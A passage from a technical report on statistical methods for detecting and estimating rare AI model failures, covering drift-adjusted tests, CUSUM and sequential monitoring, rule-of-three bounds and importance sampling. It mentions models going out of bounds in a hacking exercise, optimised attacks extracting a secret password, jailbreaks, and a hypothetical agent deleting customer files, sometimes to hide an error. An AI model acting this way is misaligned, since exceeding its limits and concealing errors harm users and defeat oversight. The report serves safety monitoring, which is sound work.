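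Which test to use depends on what the developer wants to know. The Poisson test is enough to establish that users saw hateful replies less often during GPT-5.2's sampling period. To credit the new model, the developer has to show that the rate fell by more than ordinary drift would explain. GPT-5.2's sample ran from 11 December to 31 January, and people may use ChatGPT differently over Christmas than in November.

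Replaying the same conversations through both models removes differences in use. In OpenAI's simulations, hate fell from 37.9 to 27.6 per 100,000, a smaller fall than in real use. If each simulation had about 200,000 replies, this difference would have a p-value of 0.07. The simulation also correctly predicted that hate would rise again with GPT-5.4. So the new model probably explains part of the fall in real use, but perhaps less than half.

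### Monitoring month after month

A developer that tests its counts every month will eventually get a false alarm. Twelve independent tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one. Retesting the running total adds less to this risk because successive totals share most of their data, but ten evenly spaced tests still raise the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 19%.

Testing each month separately also misses small, lasting increases. If the average is 4 failures a month, the expected total over five months is 20. A developer could see 6, 7, 6, 8 and 7 failures, a total of 34, without any month reaching the 5% level, because even 8 failures in a month has a p-value of 0.051.

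A cumulative-sum chart (CUSUM) adds up such excesses. Each month, the developer adds the new count to a running score and subtracts a reference value slightly above the usual average. If the score falls below zero, it is reset to zero. The alarm sounds when the score passes a threshold. *Tools for Attribute VSI CUSUM Charts*, the guide to the attrCUSUM software, gives an example with an average of 4, a reference value of 5 and a threshold of 8. The five counts above would take that score to 1, 3, 4, 7 and then 9, which passes the threshold.

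*Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) shows the benefit of combining evidence across observations, using maintenance data from an escalator. A CUSUM detected a change within 16 observations, even with a threshold set to give a false alarm only about once in 3,000 observations. A chart that tested each observation separately never detected the change, even when set to give a false alarm once in 50.

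For rare failures, it is better to track the gaps between them, because the developer can then update the score after every failure instead of waiting for the end of the month. Bourke (2021), in *CUSUM design for detection of event-rate increases for a Poisson process*, uses the rule

new score = max(0, old score + a − gap)

Short gaps raise the score and long gaps lower it. Bourke gives the best values of a (which he calls k, unrelated to the shape k) and the threshold h for rate increases of various sizes. For detecting a doubling of the rate, with a false alarm about once in 100 failures, a is 0.762 times the usual average gap and h is 3.598 times that gap. The score starts at half of h so that the alarm goes off sooner if a problem is present from the start.

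At 4 failures a month, the average gap is 7.5 days, so a is 5.7 days, h is 27 days and the starting score is 13.5. In an invented example, the first five gaps are 9, 4, 11, 6 and 8 days, which lower the score to 4.0. The failure rate then doubles, and the next gaps are 4, 2, 6, 1, 5, 3, 2, 7, 3, 2 and 4 days. The score rises to 14.5 after five of these gaps and to 27.7 after all eleven, which sets off the alarm 39 days after the change. The first 30 of those days include 8 failures, just too few to be significant at the 5% level in an ordinary monthly test.

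A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change. The table converts Bourke's results into months for a failure that normally occurs 4 times a month. Each column covers one size of increase and uses the chart designed for it.

| Average time between false alarms | Delay if the rate rises by half | Delay if it doubles | Delay if it triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 failures (6 months) | 1.7 months | 0.9 months | 0.4 months |
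| 100 failures (2 years) | 3.5 months | 1.6 months | 0.7 months |
| 500 failures (10 years) | 6.3 months | 2.5 months | 0.9 months |

For a failure that occurs 4 times a year, all these times would be twelve times as long.

If use is growing, the developer should count the replies between failures rather than the days, because the days between failures will decrease even if the model's behaviour stays the same. Bourke shows that his values also work for gaps counted in items, as long as no more than about 0.5% of the items are failures, and the failures here are far rarer than that.

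Clustered failures cause many more false alarms. Bourke tested the doubling chart on data with more very short and very long gaps between failures than a Poisson process produces. The average number of failures between false alarms fell from 100 to 44 with moderately irregular gaps and to 20 with very irregular ones. He advises against using his values for such data. A developer can group related failures before charting them, then choose a threshold by running the chart on simulated data with the same drift as its own records.

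### A sequential test after a release

A new model's first months call for a different kind of monitoring, because the developer then wants to know whether the failure is more common than it expected from the start. Vaccine regulators face the same problem after a launch. Their usual tool is the maximised sequential probability ratio test, which Kulldorff and Silva (2017), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, describe for Poisson counts. If c failures have occurred so far and μ were expected, the test statistic is

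LLR = (μ − c) + c · ln(c/μ)

when c is greater than μ, and zero otherwise. It measures how much better the data fit the increased rate that suits them best than the expected rate. The developer recalculates it after each failure and raises an alarm if it reaches a critical value. That value is high enough to keep the total chance of a false alarm at 5% over the whole monitoring period, however often the developer looks.

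Suppose the developer expects 4 failures a month and plans to monitor for five months, so it expects 20 in total. Kulldorff and Silva give a critical value of 3.29 if the alarm requires at least three failures. The log-likelihood ratio (LLR) reaches this value if there are 11 failures by the end of the first month, 17 by the end of the second or 33 by the end of the fifth. The 12 false claims in the first month give an LLR of 5.2, well above the critical value.

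But this test treats the expected count as exact. With the corrected forecast of 6 a month instead of 4, the same 12 claims give an LLR of 2.3, which does not raise an alarm. *Exact conditional maximized sequential probability ratio test adjusted for covariates* (2019) provides critical values for cases where the expected count is uncertain. If the forecast has a known record of errors, the developer can also simulate many launches, drawing a true rate for each from the gamma prior, and then set the critical value so that only 5% of the launches raise an alarm.

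Requiring at least three failures before an alarm raises the chance of detecting a doubled rate within 20 expected failures from 92.1% to 93.6%, and slightly shortens the average delay. A test that can raise an alarm after a single early failure uses part of its 5% allowance on very weak evidence.

The sequential test is less suitable for long-term monitoring, because a good early record delays detection of a later increase. Suppose the developer plans to monitor for 25 months, and the first ten go exactly as expected, with 40 failures. If the rate then doubles, the LLR takes nearly six months to reach its critical value of 3.71. A CUSUM with roughly the same 5% chance of a false alarm over 25 months detects the doubling in about 3.3 months, because its score can't fall below zero during the good months. The developer could use the sequential test for the first few months after a release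 and a CUSUM after that.

Both methods need adjusting if reviewers confirm failures late. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* multiplies each month's expected count by the share of cases that should have reached the database by then. If reviewers usually confirm 70% of a month's failures by the end of that month, the developer should compare the latest count with 2.8 expected failures, not 4. Adding late cases to the next count doesn't increase the chance of a false alarm, according to *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, but counting cases that reviewers later withdraw can increase it.

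### Tracking 20 behaviours at once

A developer that tests 20 independent behaviours at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, even if nothing has changed.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 20 behaviours needs a p-value below 0.0025. The total chance of a false alarm then stays below 5% even if the behaviours are related. Williams and colleagues used the same reasoning in their search for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed there were at most ten kinds and allowed a 0.5% chance of missing each.

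OpenAI published rates for nine categories of disallowed content for both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The table gives p-values for the four categories with the strongest evidence of change, based on counts calculated from those rates. The last column assumes that the invented 24% drift lasts for a whole deployment.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Poisson p-value | With 24% drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
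| Sexual content | 106 | 177 | 0.00003 | 0.15 |
| Hate | 76 | 36 | 0.0002 | 0.06 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 47 | 26 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Harassment | 141 | 112 | 0.08 | 0.52 |

Correcting for nine tests lowers the significance threshold to 0.0056. The changes in sexual content and hate easily meet it under the Poisson test, but neither does if the drift is as large and lasting as assumed here. The size of the drift therefore matters far more than the correction for multiple tests.

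Bonferroni makes real changes harder to detect. A developer that can investigate a few false alarms could use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of alarms that are false. It compares the smallest of 20 p-values with 0.0025, the second smallest with 0.005 and so on, then flags every result up to the last one that passes. For the nine categories here, it also flags only sexual content and hate under the Poisson test.

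Running many charts also makes false alarms more frequent. If each of 20 failures occurs 4 times a month and each chart gives a false alarm every two years, the developer will get one about every five weeks. To cut this to about one a year, the developer must set each chart to average 1,000 failures between false alarms, which increases the delay in detecting a doubling of the failure rate from 1.6 months to 2.9. Several alarms in the same week suggest a shared cause, so the developer should check the grader and the mix of uses before examining each failure separately.

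### Letting old counts fade

If the failure rate drifts, the combined estimate should give less weight to old counts than to new ones. The gamma posterior has a shape A, which is the number of failures it represents, and a rate parameter B, which is the exposure. Each month, the developer multiplies both by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, then adds the new data:

A = δ · (old A) + new failures

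B = δ · (old B) + new exposure

The estimate is A/B. A δ of 1 gives the ordinary formula, which weights all months equally. With a δ of 0.7, last month's count has 70% as much weight as this month's and the count before that has 49%, so the total weight is never more than about 3.3 months of data.

In the running example, the corrected forecast of 6 a month is treated as equivalent to observing 3.2 failures in 0.53 months. The forecast is still recent in the first month, so the developer adds that month's count without discounting the forecast, and applies δ from the second month on. Suppose the monthly counts are 12, 9, 10, 5, 4 and 4.

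| Month | Count | Estimate without discounting | Estimate with δ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| 2 | 9 | 9.6 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| 4 | 5 | 8.6 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 4 | 7.8 | 6.6 |
| 6 | 4 | 7.2 | 5.7 |

The last three counts average 4.3, and the discounted estimate moves toward that level faster. But if the rate hadn't changed and the low counts were luck, discounting would have thrown away useful data. The developer can choose δ by checking which value would have best predicted each next count in its past records. Quality engineers use similar averages in their control charts, and *Control Charts for Poisson Counts based on the Stein-Chen Identity* (2023) develops versions suited to different kinds of change.

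Discounting also reduces the weight of the forecast, which is a problem for very rare failures. After a year without a failure, almost nothing would remain of the 3.2 failures that the forecast counted as, and the estimate would be close to zero. To prevent this, the developer can add back a share 1 − δ of the original forecast each month, so that the estimate drifts towards the forecast when no new data contradict it. A new model should start from its own forecast.

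### How many failures it takes to detect a doubling

Before relying on any of these tests, a developer should work out what size of change it can detect. A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling in risk, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when testing only for increases.

If the old rate is known exactly, detecting a doubling takes a period in which about 9 failures would be expected at that rate. The developer raises an alarm at 15 or more failures. The chance of an alarm is about 4% if the rate hasn't changed and 79% if it has doubled. Checking continuously, instead of once at the end of the period, lowers the chance of detection only slightly. In Kulldorff and Silva's tables, a sequential test that requires at least three failures for an alarm has a 73% chance of detecting a doubling by the time 10 failures would be expected at the old rate, and a 94% chance by the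 time 20 would be.

If the old rate has to be estimated from an earlier period of equal length, that period needs more than twice as many failures. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson's tables give about 20 expected failures before the change and 40 after it for a doubling of the rate, and 66 and 99 for an increase of half. Peña (2012), in *Sample Sizes to Compare Two Poisson Rates*, found that the usual normal approximation gives somewhat smaller sample sizes, which may fall slightly short of the intended 80% chance of detecting the change.

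Detecting the change in a failure that occurs 4 times a month would therefore take a little over two months of monitoring if the old rate were known. If the old rate were unknown, it would take five months of monitoring before the change and five after. A longer record from before the change shortens the monitoring needed afterwards. With nine months of earlier data, about three months would be enough.

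OpenAI's samples of 200,000 conversations can be expected to include 20 or more failures of a given kind only if the failure rate is at least 10 per 100,000. With GPT-5.1, three of the nine categories of disallowed content had lower rates: extremism, self-harm and sexual content involving minors. A comparison with the next model could easily have missed a doubling in any of them.

Drift steeply increases the number of failures needed to detect a change in risk. The table shows approximately how many failures must be expected in each of two equal periods, at the old rate, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling beyond ordinary drift.

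| Drift in each period's average rate | Expected failures needed per period |
|---|---|
| None | 19 |
| 10% | 26 |
| 15% | 46 |
| 20% | No number is enough |

With a drift of 20%, even millions of failures would not let the developer tell how much of the difference between periods came from the model, although each period's rate would be known precisely. The developer would need data from more periods rather than more replies, or a randomised rollout in which both versions run during the same weeks.

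## Estimating failures that have never been observed

The developer's list also includes failures that no one has observed yet. Suppose one of them is deleting a customer's files without asking, and reviewers have found no cases in 3 million replies. The raw count gives a rate of zero, which is not a credible estimate, but finding no cases in that many replies does limit how common the failure can be.

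### What a count of zero rules out

If the expected count is λ, the Poisson probability of seeing no events is e^(−λ), which falls to 5% when λ is almost exactly 3. A failure frequent enough to be expected three times or more would therefore have appeared at least once with 95% probability. This gives the "rule of three" for the 95% upper bound on a rate after no events:

upper bound = 3 / exposure

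Here the bound is 1 per million replies. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

In AISI's hacking exercise, five of the seven models never went out of bounds in their combined 44 runs. If all five had the same rate, it could still be as high as 3/44, or about 7%. GPT-5.6 Sol went out of bounds in 2.9% of its runs, so the zero doesn't show that the other five were safer. Similarly, no harm was confirmed in any of the 122 runs, but the rate of harm could still be as high as 2.5%.

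The bound is weaker if the grader misses failures or if failures occur in clusters. If the grader catches only 80% of failures, 3 million replies provide as much evidence as 2.4 million would with a perfect grader, and the bound rises from 1 to 1.25 per million. If failures come in clusters of five on average, the bound of 1 per million applies to clusters, so individual failures could occur up to 5 times per million replies.

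Observing no failures also provides very little information about where the rate lies below the bound. A failure with a rate of 1 in 10 million would be absent from 3 million replies 74% of the time, and one with a rate of 1 in 10 billion would almost always be absent, so distinguishing between these rates requires a forecast.

### Adding a forecast

Suppose the calibrated forecast is 1 failure per million replies and k is 3. The forecast count in 3 million replies is 3, so the forecast gets a weight of 3/(3 + 3), or one half. If no failures are observed in those replies, the combined estimate is half the forecast count of 3 plus half the observed count of 0, which is 1.5 failures in 3 million replies, or 0.5 per million. The posterior for the expected count in 3 million replies is a gamma distribution with shape 3 and rate parameter 2. Its 95th percentile is 3.15 failures, or 1.05 per million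 replies.

That almost matches the rule of three, but only by coincidence. The table shows how the answer changes with the forecast and k. All rates are per million replies.

| Forecast | k | Chance of no events under the forecast | Combined estimate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 13% | 0.50 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 10 | 7% | 0.77 | 1.21 |
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 49% | 0.09 | 0.42 |
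| 0.1 | 3 | 75% | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.08% | 0.91 | 1.91 |
| None (all rates equally likely) | – | – | 0.33 | 1.00 |

When k is 3, forecasts that differ by a factor of 100 produce estimates that differ by a factor of 10. The forecast of 10 per million also fails the check for conflict, because it gives less than a 0.1% chance of seeing no events.

When a failure has never been observed, a smaller k, which means trusting the forecast less, lowers the estimate. This is because a gamma distribution with a small k puts a lot of probability on rates close to zero, and those rates best fit a count of zero. It is therefore more cautious to round k up in this case, although rounding down is more cautious when a failure has occurred more often than predicted.

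A gamma prior also assumes that the failure is possible. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a safeguard has made it impossible, and keeps the forecast of 1 per million with k = 3 in case it hasn't. After 3 million replies without a failure, the chance that it is impossible rises to 89%. The estimate is then 0.06 per million, compared with 0.5 from the gamma prior alone, and this ninefold difference comes entirely from the developer's judgement about the safeguard.

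### Kinds of failure that nobody has defined

The rule of three applies to a failure that someone has defined and looked for. Williams and colleagues also wanted to test GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misaligned behaviour, and they registered a prediction that none would occur in 0.003% or more of ChatGPT replies.

That threshold follows from a similar calculation. The dataset had about 700,000 conversations, and a new type counted as detectable if it occurred at least 10 times. The calculation allowed a 0.5% chance of missing each of up to ten new types. A Poisson count with a mean of 20 has a 0.5% chance of falling below 10, so the threshold is 20 in 700,000, or 2.9 per 100,000.

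For one known failure, no events in 700,000 replies would give an upper bound of 0.43 per 100,000. If a failure must occur ten times to be detected, rather than once, the bound rises to 2.2, and allowing for ten types of failure raises it to 2.9. Rarer types can easily go undetected. Extremism occurred in 0.8 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.2, and a new type of failure that rare would have a 94% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. A type just below the 2.9 bound would occur almost 29,000 times in a billion replies.

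The calculation assumes that the audit misses no type this frequent. If it recognised only a random half of the occurrences, the threshold would double to 5.7 per 100,000. If it could not recognise some type at all, perhaps because the evidence was in files the audit did not include, auditing more conversations would not reveal it. Williams and colleagues also treat coverage as depending on both sample size and the audit's sensitivity.

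### Extrapolating from near misses

Deployment simulation can't forecast a rate of 1 per million if the simulated replies contain no failures. But a model can answer the same query in different ways, so a query that got a safe answer may have had a small chance of getting a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures that chance for each query and extrapolates from the highest values.

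1. Estimate each test query's failure probability p, either by sampling many replies or by calculating how likely the model is to write one particular harmful reply.
2. Convert p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to predict the riskiest of n queries.

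The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three distributions, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution. Under that assumption, −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

In this invented example, the developer has tested 1,000 queries, so it has measured the top two rows and extrapolated the rest.

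| One query in | has a failure probability of at least |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

Written as powers of ten, the probabilities have exponents of −6, −4, −2.7, −1.8 and −1.2, each two thirds of the one before. Averaging over all queries gives 1.3 failures per million replies, so 1,000 test replies would almost certainly contain no failures. More than 90% of that average comes from queries rarer than one in 1,000, which the developer has never seen, so the forecast depends almost entirely on the line staying straight for those queries.

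Jones and colleagues tested the Gumbel method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance and used 100 to 1,000 of them to predict the risk of the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The predicted probability was within a factor of ten of the true one 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a base-10 log scale), compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are a concern because they give false reassurance, and the Gumbel method underestimated the probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

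They also predicted the chance that at least one of n replies would match a particular harmful text, which is closer to a failure rate. With 1,000 test queries, the average error was a factor of 20. If forecasts of failure rates are that far off, k is about 0.3, so such a forecast would carry less weight than one observed event.

Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence because it can be calculated without sampling, but a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. Their predictions for the riskiest query were off by an average factor of only 1.5, but by an average of 17 percentage points in absolute terms. This suggests that the riskiest queries often elicited the keyword, and large multiplicative errors are unlikely when a probability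 is already high.

### Why the line bends, and training it straight

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) divides the error of the Gumbel forecast into three parts. The first is noise from relying on ten scores, which usually makes the forecast slightly too high. The second arises when the true tail is curved rather than straight, and it can make the forecast too high or too low. The third arises when deployment contains a rare kind of query that the test set lacks, which makes the forecast too low.

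This last error can be arbitrarily large. Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request that it should refuse. A million test prompts would probably include none of these, but ten billion real ones would include about a hundred. The scores of ordinary prompts may show no sign that such prompts exist.

The error also occurs on prompts from real users. Schwarzer and Niekum took toxic prompts from WildChat and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models they tested. These prompts are a harder test than the ones Jones and colleagues generated, because people rather than a single model wrote them.

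Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model to make the forecast accurate. They repeatedly split inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, forecast the deployment's highest scores from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the squared error. In their main language-model experiment, the model had to keep a password secret from users trying to extract it. About 0.3% of the prompts were optimised attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts usually had none, while a deployment of 891 usually had at least one.

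The new method cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, which makes the typical error about eight times smaller. Training the model only to leak less cut the squared error by a factor of less than 6. In a simulated maze with traps, however, the new method and ordinary training improved the forecast about equally, by factors of 14 and 15. Correcting the forecasts for their average error raised these factors to 52 and 26, respectively.

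A model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained without a safeguard and with a fixed split, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest leak probability rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore blocks the part of each update that would raise a risk score. Another version, designed to change the model as little as possible, cut the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2.

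The method is promising but unproven for large commercial models. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters, and the main experiments used artificial tasks in which the original forecast was expected to fail. Training also requires sets of scored inputs as large as those seen in deployment, including the rare kinds that matter, so it can't prepare a model for a kind of attack nobody has thought of. A developer that adopted the method would have to estimate m and k again, because its past forecasts came from models trained differently.

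### Making the failure common

Importance sampling avoids extrapolation by drawing replies from a modified model that fails often. It then gives each failure a weight that reflects how much less likely the original model was to write the same reply:

estimated failure probability = average of [p(reply) / q(reply)] × [1 for a failure, 0 otherwise]

p(reply) is the original model's probability of writing the reply, and q(reply) is the modified model's. Suppose the modified model fails half the time, and it is 5,000 times as likely as the original to write each failing reply. The average is then 0.5 × 1/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. The developer would get about 250 failures from 500 of the modified model's replies, whereas 500 replies from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing none.

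Real weights are unequal, and a few replies with very large weights can dominate the average. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem by keeping the modified model close to the original. They create the modified model by pushing the original's internal activations in a direction associated with harmful answers, then blend its next-word probabilities with the original's or let the original finish the reply. On tests of harmful answers, flattery and made-up facts, their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

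They also found that Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts. Rewording a request had an even larger effect. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, one of 25 ordinary paraphrases raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19%. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how often a service's users will get harmful answers.

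The accuracy claims don't cover the rarest failures. Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with 10,000 ordinary samples per request and left out requests for which those samples contained no harmful answer. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, and nobody has verified those. The researchers also tested whether estimates from some queries predict the worst risk among others, with good results, but they split paraphrases of the same 309 requests at random, so most of the "unseen" queries were probably rewordings of requests in the evaluation set.

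Importance sampling can also search over inputs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often random text would make a small model choose a particular next word, with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They found the true values by running the model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, and allowed each method 65,536 runs. Importance sampling did better than extrapolating from the model's internal activations, and both beat ordinary sampling.

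However, the search has to find an input that triggers the failure. In later tests on the same problem, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest outputs. The paper instead uses multilevel splitting, which breaks a tiny probability into a product of larger ones. For example, a chance of 1 in a billion could be split into nine steps of 1 in 10. At each step, the method keeps the cases closest to failure and makes small random changes to produce more like them.

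Parulekar and Liu found no method that was best for every purpose. Splitting usually did better when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more, an older method could do better because it tended to overestimate. A developer should therefore decide how bad an underestimate would be before choosing an estimator.

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. It estimates the chance of a violation for different shares of malicious users. The average error was 2.6%, although the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. The method requires labelled examples of the failure, so it is useful for a known failure whose rate may change, but not for one that nobody has ever produced.

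Importance sampling misses any kind of failure that the modified model hardly ever produces. If the original model sometimes deletes files by mistake and sometimes to hide an error, but the modified model only deletes them by mistake, a finite sample will probably give too low an estimate. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of building modified models, using a billion labelled replies from a small language model. No method both took little compute and faithfully reproduced the original's failures. Prompts and changes to activations took little compute but produced an unrepresentative set of failures. Fine-tuning on real examples produced a more representative set but took about a million model runs, mostly to find the examples.

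For now, it is best to treat an importance-sampling estimate as another forecast, with m and k learned from how such estimates have performed. Outside researchers usually can't produce these estimates for a commercial model because Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the model's weights.

### When the conditions of use change

Even a long record without failures applies only to the conditions in which the developer collected it. Suppose 2.9 million of the 3 million replies came from ordinary chat and 100,000 from agents working on customers' files. With no failures in 100,000 replies, the upper bound on the agents' failure rate is 30 per million. If agents grow to half of all use, the upper bound on the overall rate therefore rises from 1 per million to 15 per million.

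Extrapolated forecasts also become less accurate when the inputs change. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts in their password game only from the mildest type of attack, the squared error of the original model's forecast rose from 3.1 to 13.8.

Peter Popov argues in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* (2025) that a model with a single failure rate hides this problem. His example has five driving conditions, each with its own accident rate. The worst has about 6.6 accidents per 1,000 miles and was expected to make up 10% of driving. A fleet then drives 500 miles without an accident, 127 of them in the worst condition.

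In a single-rate model, observing no accidents raises the probability that the overall rate is at most 1 accident per 1,000 miles from 2.8% to 5.4%. In Popov's model, which updates both the accident rate in each condition and the share of driving in each, the probability falls to 2.3%. The estimated accident rate falls slightly in every condition, but the expected share of driving in the most dangerous condition rises from 10% to 23%. The expected overall rate therefore rises from 2.3 to 2.5 accidents per 1,000 miles.

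The result depends on treating the test miles as evidence of where people will drive. If engineers chose difficult roads on purpose, the worst condition should keep its 10% share, and the expected rate would fall to 2.0. Popov also assumes that driving in one condition reveals nothing about safety in another. The single-rate model assumes the opposite, that a mile on an empty motorway is as informative about city traffic as a mile in the city. The truth is probably somewhere between the two. Popov is still right that a developer should record exposure separately for each kind of use and weight the results by the mix of uses it expects after release, and this applies to chatbots as much as to cars.

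### Assuming the worst prior

A developer may also doubt its prior, since observing no failures does little to correct it. Conservative Bayesian inference, which researchers developed for safety-critical software, requires only part of a prior. The developer states the lowest failure rate it considers possible and its confidence θ that the rate is at or below some value. The method then uses the prior that fits those statements and gives the least confidence in the safety claim.

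According to Popov's account, the worst prior puts all its probability on just two rates: x₁, at or below the stated value, and x₃, at or above it. If L(x) is the probability of the observed count when the rate is x, then:

confidence in the claim = θ · L(x₁) / [θ · L(x₁) + (1 − θ) · L(x₃)]

Suppose the developer is 50% confident that its file-deletion rate is at most 0.1 per million and wants to claim it is below 1 per million. After 3 million replies without a failure, the worst choices are 0.1 for x₁ and 1 for x₃. L is then e^(−0.3), or 0.74, for the low rate and e^(−3), or 0.05, for the high one. The confidence in the claim is 0.74/(0.74 + 0.05), or 94%, and calculating it doesn't require assuming a gamma distribution.

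Because of this caution, the developer's confidence that the rate is at most 0.1 per million stays at its initial 50%, however long the failure-free record gets. In the worst prior, the two possible rates are 0.1 per million and very slightly more, which no amount of data could distinguish.

A single failure also changes the method's result drastically. If the developer says that the rate can't be lower than 1 per billion, one deletion in the 3 million replies cuts the confidence in the claim from 94% to 2%, because the worst prior now puts x₁ at 1 per billion, where even one failure is very unlikely. Raising the minimum to 10 per billion gives 16%, so the result depends heavily on a minimum that hardly anyone could justify. A gamma prior with k = 1 and the same 50% chance of a rate below 0.1 per million would leave the confidence above 99.9% after the same failure.

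Popov finds the same behaviour in his driving example. After two accidents in 500 miles, conservative inference gives about a 1 in 750,000 chance that the rate is at most 1 per 1,000 miles, while his five-condition model gives 2.2%. He also points out that the method isn't always conservative, because it too assumes a single rate. After 500 miles without an accident, conservative inference leaves the probability at 2.8%, while the five-condition model lowers it to 2.3%.

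The developer could apply conservative inference to each kind of use separately, but it has only 100,000 replies without a failure for agents. With the same starting beliefs, its confidence that agents delete files less than once per million replies would rise from 50% to 52%.
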